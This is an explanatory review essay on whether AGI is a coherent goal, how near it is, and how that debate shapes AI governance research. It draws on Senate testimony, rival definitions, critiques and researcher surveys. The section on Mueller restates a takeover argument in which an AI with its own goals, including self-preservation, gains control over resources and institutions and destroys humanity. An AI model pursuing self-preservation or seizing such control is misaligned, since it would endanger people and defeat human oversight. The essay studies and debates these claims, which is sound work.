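# Is AGI a speculative hypothesis or a near-term engineering target? The dispute and its effect on AI governance research

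## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. By most accounts nobody has built it yet, although several of the largest technology companies are trying, and a few executives now think one of these companies has succeeded. People who study how governments and companies should control AI disagree about whether to plan for AGI now. Some treat it as a conjecture that may never come true and should not set today's research or policy agenda. Others treat it as something that organisations are building and may finish soon, so they think governments need to start adapting laws and institutions now.

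*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee for 17 September 2024, describes this split. Toner, a policy researcher, helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2021 to November 2023. Toner wrote that people in public and policy conversations often treated talk of AGI as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", but that for scientists and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, AGI was "an entirely serious goal". According to Toner, many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

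Toner was well placed to judge, but this is her impression, and she offered no survey of either group. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that AGI is "very far from science fiction" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the six hearings in the series and found senators who accepted the industry's promises about future AI but left out its caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told them that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If Toner is right, dismissal was common in Washington, but some of the officials most interested in AI were inclined to believe too much of what the industry promised.

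### Two definitions and a system that divides them

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Applying this definition means looking at jobs. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who appeared beside Toner, quoted it to the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) and added that companies were raising billions of dollars towards the goal.

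Other definitions concern the mind and leave jobs out. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at a well-educated adult, whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" an AI has to equal or surpass. To make this measurable they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results. It gave them ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system has to reach 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Neither earned anything for storing long-term memories. (OpenAI has released stronger models since.)

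Suppose a company rents out a fleet of AI workers. They write software, keep accounts, draft contracts and, through robots, stack shelves and drive lorries, all without hour-to-hour direction. They do most paid work better than the people they replaced. But they cannot form lasting memories. A worker that meets a new colleague on Monday needs a note to recognise her on Tuesday, and it never improves at a job through practice. The company works around this by dividing the work into short tasks and attaching notes to each one. The fleet is AGI by OpenAI's definition, but not on the ten-part scale, where it can score at most 90%.

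Hendrycks and colleagues describe a profile much like this one and call it a form of "amnesia". They might well doubt that such a fleet could hold down most jobs, since they argue that long inputs and search tools are poor substitutes for memory when a task runs for days or weeks. That doubt is about engineering, because the charter's wording doesn't require a memory. A system could also meet their definition but not the charter's. A machine with the mind of a well-educated adult and no body could score 100% on their scale, which leaves out physical skill, and still be worse than electricians at wiring a house.

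*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts published definitions of AGI by what they count as the achievement: performance on tasks, the replacement of workers, a place on a ladder of capability levels, a profile on psychological tests, or efficiency in learning new skills. A further position sets no threshold at all. The paper then tests one claim against all of them, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the ladder, the psychological tests or the learning measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve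 less weight than the variation among them.

When OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, responded in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive had given a definition of AGI or a test for it. Researchers have no generally accepted test either.

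The dispute arises partly because "AGI" has come to stand for two things, breadth of ability and level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the observation that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser also reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who cares about breadth and so thinks AGI arrived several years ago, with language models. Someone who requires both breadth and a high level can disagree with him while accepting the same facts about those models.

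For a time, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Willison (2026) has collected the successive wordings of a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Under one version, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft now has a licence to the models and products through 2032, and that date does not depend on a panel's decision.

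### Three questions

Arguments about AGI tend to run three questions together:

- Is AGI a coherent idea?
- When might it arrive?
- What should governance researchers assume in the meantime?

Doubts about whether AGI is a coherent concept start from the word "general". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). She argues that mental abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this description isn't general, because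 it covers only human talents and leaves out the physical ones. If critics like these are right, nobody can say when AGI will arrive, because the term doesn't refer to anything definite. It would still make sense to ask when AI will do most paid work or most scientific research.

An opinion piece in Time about the Toner hearing merges the questions in its first two sentences, where AGI goes from "the realm of science fiction" to "a distant speculation" to "an impending reality" that demands immediate attention. Those sentences make separate claims about whether AGI exists, how good the evidence is, how soon it will come and what readers should do. An argument for any one of these claims doesn't settle the others.

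People combine the answers in different ways. Many people in the AI companies expect AGI within years, yet Toner told the subcommittee that the companies often argue the science is too young for regulation. Leach regards the promises about AGI as hype but wants firmer regulation because of the harm existing systems already do, from discrimination to energy use. Toner would not commit to a date ("I do not know how long we have") and thought policymakers could do without a perfect definition. It was enough for her that companies were spending billions on machines to take over more and more human tasks and seemed to be making progress. She proposed measures such as transparency rules, outside audits and whistleblower protections, which would help with present-day AI even if AGI never came.

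What researchers should assume about AGI depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Homeowners buy fire insurance even when they think a fire is very unlikely. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about definitions of AGI, arguing that false alarms are acceptable when a definition triggers precautions but not when it supports a public ruling that AGI has arrived. A researcher might sensibly use a loose definition for the first purpose and a strict one for the second.

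### Hypothetical, speculative, target

Much of this dispute depends on the words "hypothetical", "speculative" and "target", which describe different properties. Something hypothetical does not exist yet, a speculative claim has weak evidence behind it, and a target is something that somebody is trying to build.

Spending effort and money on a goal proves that people intend to reach it, but is only indirect evidence that they can, since investors may know something outsiders don't, or may all be wrong. In 1962 a crewed Moon landing was both hypothetical and a target, and engineers had good grounds for thinking it possible. Perpetual-motion machines were also hypothetical, and inventors worked on them for centuries even though physics rules them out.

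AGI can be speculative, near-term and an engineering target at once. OpenAI writes in its charter that "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain" and that it "will attempt to directly build" AGI. Whether AGI is speculative also depends on the claim being made. Companies' attempts to build it are well documented, while the claim that one of them will succeed within three years is a forecast whose reasoning people can check. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate at an earlier hearing that success would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but Leach notes that Russell did not explain there how he arrived at the sum.

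AGI could also be a serious goal despite the two dismissals that Toner reported, that it is science fiction or marketing. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of the industry, traces how companies adopted the term for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later made it central to their marketing, but a firm can advertise AGI and also try to build it. Information Age reported that Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". A few months earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, without defining the term.

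Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* is a small illustration of the dispute. The first sentence of a May 2024 copy calls AGI "a type of artificial intelligence", while a 2026 copy calls it "a hypothetical type". This doesn't establish a trend, since editors may have added and removed the word many times in between. More importantly, the 2024 copy already included both views of AGI. Further down, it says that complete forms of AGI "remain speculative" and that building AGI is a primary goal of companies such as OpenAI. These statements are consistent, but readers who saw only one of them would have very different ideas of whether AGI deserved attention, depending on which one they saw.

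### Why credibility matters to governance research

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, company practices and international agreements that shape how AI is built and used. Researchers cannot pass a law or delay a product. Their work has an effect when somebody with power accepts it as competent and relevant, and officials often have little means of checking it themselves. Senator Dick Durbin, who introduced himself at the 2024 hearing as a "liberal arts lawyer", said it is tough to regulate an entity "if you don't understand it".

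Officials consider who is speaking. In Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal introduces Toner by her posts at Georgetown and on OpenAI's board, and by her earlier work advising policymakers and grant makers. Senator Josh Hawley valued the witnesses because they had seen the companies from inside and had less of a financial interest than the executives who had testified earlier. Scholars apply other standards. Leach, who compiled a list of witnesses to study industry influence, puts Toner under "Academia, formerly Tech Industry", so a critic may take into account the same background that impressed the senators. Funders decide which questions people get paid to study, and a topic that sounds like science fiction is hard to defend to a cautious board.

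Researchers can lose standing with these audiences whether they treat AGI as imminent or as speculative. A researcher who warns that it is close looks like a crank or a propagandist for the companies if the predicted date passes without it. One who wrongly dismisses it will have left officials without advice when they most needed it. Colleagues can mock a bold warning the day it appears, while an omission may take years to show.

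Several kinds of evidence bear on whether to treat AGI as a speculative hypothesis or a near-term engineering target. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether AGI makes sense as a goal. Forecasts, expert surveys and tests of AI systems give estimates of how near it is. Researchers have described how taking AGI seriously affected their reputations. Laws and official documents show what governments call advanced AI, experiments show how audiences respond to warnings about it, and studies of publications show which questions governance researchers work on.

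## Arguments over whether AGI is a coherent goal

People who call AGI an engineering target assume that engineers can aim at it. Several critics deny this, and most of their arguments don't depend on how fast AI is improving. Some think the term refers to nothing in particular. Others think pursuing AGI damages research, or that fear of it comes from mistakes about what intelligence can do.

### Whether the term refers to anything

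*The Myth of AGI* (2025), by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, argues that the term "AGI" is too vague to name any technology that is about to appear, and that the vagueness suits the people who use it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no one-sentence definition. But a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

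Hanna and Bender say executives use the term "AGI" to inspire awe, as they once used "AI", and to raise private and public money. They say it also gives executives an answer to complaints about AI's present effects. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, reportedly said people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also link promises of AGI to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives approved in 2025.

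Even if some groups benefit from the term "AGI", that doesn't show that the term is meaningless. A drug company profits from the word "cure", but that doesn't show that its drug fails or that the word is meaningless.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the complaint to AI as a whole. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the phrase in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and Bender regards it as a marketing term from the start. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and translate between languages. Bender argues that these are separate systems with separate purposes, and that the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This argument was stronger ten years ago, before a single language model could translate, write software and solve competition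 mathematics. Bender thinks such models seem impressive largely because people imagine a mind behind fluent text, but one program can do many jobs whether or not it has a mind.

Defenders of the term reply that vague words can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men plainly are. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but argue that humans plainly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator plainly doesn't. For the cases in between, they propose inferring intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, as people do with one another. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance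 such as gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers and so were already AGI.

This reply shows that a vague term can still have meaning, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular system is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues placed GPT-5 well short of AGI a few months before Chen and colleagues declared that AGI had arrived. Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the Nature piece, also criticised the piece's argument. Daniel Story pointed out that it starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by performance at all, since a large enough table of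 stored answers could in principle produce the right output without any intelligence.

People who argue about AGI disagree about which criteria count, so the term is harder to settle than an ordinary vague word like "bald", which everyone agrees depends on hair. Aguilera Briones likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one that expresses approval and that rival parties each apply in their own favour. In 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence, a disagreement that more test results wouldn't have settled.

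*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a related objection to the phrase "human-level". The phrase has no fixed point of reference, because humans differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. James Watt dealt with similar variation among horses by stipulating how much work a standard horse does. Hendrycks and colleagues did much the same when they chose a well-educated adult as their standard, but other people need not accept that choice. Hanna and Bender are right that an official who hears that AGI is three years away learns little until the speaker explains which definition they mean. Important developments in AI could still be three years away, even if the term is unclear.

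### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AGI is a poor goal even if the term has a meaning. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The paper describes six "traps" that AI researchers already fall into and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Its sixteen authors work at universities, research institutes and companies including Google and Hugging Face.

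The Illusion of Consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they have the same goal. Journalists and researchers repeat claims about AGI as though everyone meant the same thing by it. The paper doesn't object to disagreement itself. Scholars of privacy and fairness also disagree about their central terms, but many of them know it and argue openly about the values behind each definition.

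"Supercharging Bad Science" is the trap of testing a claim too vague to be disproved. One research team treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether it matched human imagination. Researchers also keep experimenting until they find a good result, then present it as though they had set out to test it. A vague goal makes this easier because almost any result can count as a step towards AGI.

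Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Calling an ability intelligent, like calling a body healthy, involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having, even though the formula looks neutral.

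In a Goal Lottery, luck or incentives lead people to a goal they couldn't justify on its merits. Luck had a similar effect on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, which revived in the 2010s largely because suitable chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count OpenAI's definition of AGI as a Goal Lottery because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. They also include the race for top benchmark scores, which brings researchers money and reputation even though the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use.

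Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmer's term for shortcuts that have to be fixed later. Developers take such a shortcut when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The paper counts at least eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including doing many tasks, learning any task after suitable training, and coping with data unlike the training data. Nobody can write down the normal operating conditions of a system that is supposed to work anywhere, so engineers can't test it the way they test a bridge against the loads it will carry.

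Normalized Exclusion occurs when a small group sets goals for everyone else. The paper cites the $100 billion profit test and expresses doubt that it would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. It also criticizes companies for announcing machines that can replace experts, and journalists for repeating these claims without asking the experts.

They recommend specificity, pluralism and inclusion. Researchers should state exactly what they want to achieve, and the field should pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. Users, data workers, specialists from other fields and people the results will affect should help choose the goals.

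The claim that AGI makes matters worse is most convincing for the Illusion of Consensus and Generality Debt, because both problems come from the words themselves. It is weaker for the other problems, since researchers chase benchmarks and companies chase profits whether or not AGI is the goal, and the paper doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. Many AI researchers seem to share the paper's priorities. *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that 77% of the experts in one poll put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But a researcher could choose that answer and still want AGI eventually.

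Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should keep the goal and define it better. They credit one proposal, a scale of AGI levels like the one for self-driving cars, with avoiding some of the traps, and they admit that other proposals may do better. They answer that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think people now attach so much hope and fear to the word that careful definitions can't counteract them.

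Another reply is that engineers can make progress towards a goal before anyone has defined it well. In 1956, McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but they never defined intelligence. The topics they proposed to study included neural networks, which are now the basis of language models. Yet Bender describes how people carried on with translation, speech and image processing, often without calling it AI, when funders lost patience with the overall goal during the "AI winters". So the reply supports AGI as an ambition that attracts people and money, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build this month or a regulator decide whether a company has succeeded.

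*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, also rejects AGI as a goal but proposes another. It requires a goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable. The paper argues that OpenAI's definition isn't measurable because evaluators would have to test a system against an ever-growing list of tasks. It responds to the complaint that this is a quibble about words by arguing that words matter a great deal when they define the aim of an entire field. Its proposed goal is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. The paper would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

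Somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important, which is the kind of value judgement Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to acknowledge. LeCun's objection to the word "general" also gives governance researchers little reassurance, because he and his co-authors propose building machines that outdo people at every important task.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy at Georgia Tech, is more concerned with the effect of AGI on governments. His article *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) appeared in the Journal of Cyber Policy. When he released a first version in 2024, the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, summarised it as an attack on three linked fallacies behind predictions of human extinction. Written out as an argument, the reasoning he opposes runs:

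1. Engineers can build a machine with general intelligence of the kind people have.
2. The machine will have goals of its own, including self-preservation.
3. Its superior intelligence will give it unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.
4. AGI could therefore destroy humanity, and governments must act urgently to prevent this.

Mueller denies all three premises. He concludes that the myth of an all-powerful AGI diverts attention from the risks of particular AI applications and encourages overregulation and central control of the digital economy. An argument for fearing AGI that needs all three premises fails if any of them is false. People who fear AGI can answer by defending the premises or by showing that the danger doesn't depend on them.

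LeCun and his co-authors give Mueller some support on general intelligence. They point out that Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet a programmer can now write a program that plays much better without great difficulty. They argue that people's intelligence seems general to them because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem. A system with limited energy will do better by concentrating on some problems than by spreading that energy over all of them.

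When LeCun made the argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis publicly accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747. LeCun and his co-authors answer that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a sliver of all possible problems. That is true, but it doesn't rule out AGI in the ordinary sense, which only has to match people, not solve every possible problem.

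*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The essay addresses two objections: that computers can do whatever brains do because brains are physical systems, and that rising test scores show machines acquiring general abilities. A simpler objection is that engineers don't have to model a thing to equal its performance. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without any model of a grandmaster's brain. The impossibility claim looks more plausible for work such as negotiation, where doing well requires predicting other people.

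Some arguments that AI is dangerous don't rely on general intelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of runaway AI, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which shares three authors with the later paper on the six traps, notes that Bostrom denied that superintelligence requires "general" intelligence. Refuting the premise about general intelligence therefore doesn't refute his argument.

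Mueller complains that people project human desires onto software when they talk about machine goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) answers a different Müller, but it suggests a reply. It observes that people reconsider their goals, while a Go-playing program and an imaginary machine that single-mindedly makes paperclips do not, and argues that this human flexibility may reflect confusion rather than greater intelligence. If so, a very capable machine could pursue a fixed goal that somebody gave it, without any human-like desires.

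The thought experiment answers the charge of anthropomorphism, but it can't show that real systems will behave this way. Chen and colleagues, who think AGI is already here, concede that language models don't form independent goals and that even AI agents typically act only when a user starts a task. A malicious user can still give them a harmful goal.

Mueller's argument about power is stronger. Intelligence alone doesn't move lorries or command armies. But Mueller argues against "unlimited" control, and a catastrophe would require much less. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a related argument, that humanity will have several distinct opportunities to stop an existential threat from AI before it materialises, and concludes that this isn't a compelling reason to discount the risk. That conclusion leaves the question open but doesn't show that the danger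 is real.

One can also leave general intelligence out of the discussion. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software faster than engineers can repair them. A regulator can test for this ability and respond to it without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent or has goals of its own. Similarly, in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), Toner recommends that people who expect everything to change after a certain point name that point and explain why it matters. One of her examples is the full automation of AI research and development, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion" as AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

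Mueller's doubts about general intelligence don't undermine worries of this kind. But answering him this way concedes part of his point, because it replaces AGI with specific abilities. Some of the substitutes could also be disputed for as long as AGI has been, such as another of Toner's examples, AI that is as adaptable as humans. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

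### A small chance of a very large effect

One can quantify the fire-insurance argument for studying AGI by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest about the future of AI, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, a low figure by the contest's standards. If such a catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be about 128 million lives. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected loss would exceed a million. Salaries for a few hundred researchers look cheap by comparison, provided their work has some prospect of reducing the risk.

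Stakes this large can seem to justify almost anything. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful, but they think the published probabilities are speculation expressed as numbers. Unlike an alien invasion, AGI is something companies are openly spending billions of dollars to bring about. That is a reason to look into it, but it doesn't help anyone tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

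Bates also warns that averages mislead when an estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. If there is one chance in ten that the true risk is 20%, and nine in ten that it is 0.1%, the average is about 2%, which is wrong in either case. A government that planned for a 2% risk would do far too much or far too little, so it would gain a great deal from learning which case it was in. This uncertainty therefore strengthens the argument for research but makes drastic policies harder to defend.

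Mueller denies the very large effect, so anyone who uses this argument against him has to establish that effect before multiplying it by a small probability. The argument also gives no reason to prioritize AGI over other unlikely disasters or to think AGI is near. It can justify paying some people to study the question and taking precautions that require little money or effort. A law that halted AI research would need better evidence, because the losses it caused would be large and certain.

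### Hype and nearness

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why an idea with so many critics attracts so much money. Unlike ordinary hype, which surrounds a product or a breakthrough and soon fades, "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now. The paper calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that scientists and companies present through scenarios, prototypes and technical documents, so that audiences take it for knowledge.

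The fiction then influences what engineers build. Executives describe a machine that could do almost anything, and the description is loose enough for investors with quite different hopes to fund it. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record at the time for a private technology company. The money pays for computers and staff, who build real products such as ChatGPT. These products make the larger promise more believable and bring in more money. Meanwhile, officials and researchers begin to plan around the future the companies described.

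Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that keep this going. "Constitutive" uncertainties concern the technology itself, and "consequential" ones concern its effects.

| Uncertainty | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual (constitutive) | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI leave the word undefined |
| Application (constitutive) | What people would use AGI for | Hassabis has spoken of curing diseases and colonising the galaxy |
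| Temporal (constitutive) | When AGI will arrive | Company leaders have given dates from 2026 to 2030 |
| Value (constitutive) | How AGI would make money | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set a profit target in place of a technical test |
| Governance (consequential) | Who should control AGI | Altman warned senators of its dangers, while some investors oppose regulation |
| Economic (consequential) | What would happen to work and wealth | Altman predicts abundance, while others expect job losses and inequality |
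| Geopolitical (consequential) | Which countries would gain power | Military analysts compare AGI to nuclear weapons |
| Existential (consequential) | Whether AGI would save or destroy humanity | Some proponents hope to upload their minds, while others fear extinction |
| Ethical (consequential) | What people owe to future generations | The investor Marc Andreessen has called preventable deaths from slower AI a form of murder |

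The analysis draws on selected public statements, which show how promoters talk but can't show that their promises are false. The promoters' loose definitions do make those promises hard to check. The paper asserts at one point that AGI is a fiction because it isn't technically feasible, but its support for this is a list of researchers who doubt current methods, and it also cites others who think AGI already exists.

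Not all predicted dates for AGI have moved later. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In December 2025, The Decoder reported him saying that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. But the meaning of AGI may have changed, since minimal AGI only has to handle many of the cognitive tasks that people do. Sceptics can change their tests too, and Chen and colleagues complain about critics who always predict failure just beyond what machines have most recently achieved.

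Calling AGI hype does not show that AGI is far away. Hype is claiming more than the evidence supports, which people can do whether little or much work remains. Hyped technologies can be near, as railways were in Victorian Britain, or far off, as machine translation was in the 1960s. Investors lost fortunes on absurd railway schemes, but Britain still got its railways. Bender recounts how American funders cut back AI research after a 1966 report found great enthusiasm and lacklustre results, and good automatic translation took decades longer.

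Hype might even bring AGI closer. If exaggerated promises raise tens of billions of dollars for research, engineers may overcome some obstacles sooner. But the money could also go to the wrong research. LeCun thinks the industry is repeating an old mistake by relying on language models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that AI companies once committed entirely to expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, during the decades when most researchers neglected deep learning.

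People who sell AGI have reasons to say that it is close, so their predicted dates deserve less trust. Trusting those dates less leaves a researcher more uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't establish a later date.

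## Surveys, forecasts and test results on how near AGI is

Besides company leaders' predictions, dates for AGI come from surveys of researchers, forecasters' bets, and analysts' extrapolations of trends in computing power and test scores. These last three sources give dates from 2027 to 2116, and much of that range comes from differences in how people ask the question.

### What AI researchers expect

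The most recent large survey of AI researchers took place in 2023, so it can't reflect anything that AI did in 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports its results, including forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents in 2023 estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive by various years, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047.

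The survey also asked 774 participants about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The curve for this question crossed 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the curve for machines doing every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close together.

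Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, suggest that full automation comes later because businesses must also deploy the technology. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers who checked the drafts found invented citations and conflated concepts.) But respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

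The date for full automation was also later in the 2017 survey, as it was in 2023. The average respondent in 2017 gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, but also a 10% chance within 20 years.

Dates also move from one survey to the next:

| Year of survey | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Machines do every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
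| 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also resurveyed some respondents from the earlier survey. Their date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The HLMI date then moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a year's news can move the average that far, the 2047 date is a poor guide to what researchers would say after the results of 2026.

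People who answer surveys about AGI may also differ from those who don't. Only 21% of the researchers contacted for the 2017 survey replied. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of long-range forecasting, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who answer such questions almost certainly consider AGI a meaningful topic already. Selection was a more obvious problem in a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the survey's 170 respondents included 29 leading AI researchers and 72 people who had attended a conference on AGI. Bostrom relied on surveys of this sort in *Superintelligence* when he concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of the century.

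The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) polled 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. In a result that critics of the industry often cite, 76% of respondents said that "'scaling up current AI approaches' to yield AGI" was "'unlikely' or 'very unlikely' to succeed", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The panel behind the report gave technical reasons for doubt. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel said that current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked human-like memory for events.

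The 76% figure is good evidence that most of these researchers, in 2024 or early 2025, did not think more computing power and data would be enough for AGI, but it is little guide to how long AGI will take, because this question was not about dates. A respondent could think that AGI needs one more idea and expect somebody to have that idea next year. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 who doubted that steam engines would ever power a practical aeroplane would have been right, but the Wright brothers flew with a petrol engine three years later. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes, because companies add new training methods to their models every year.

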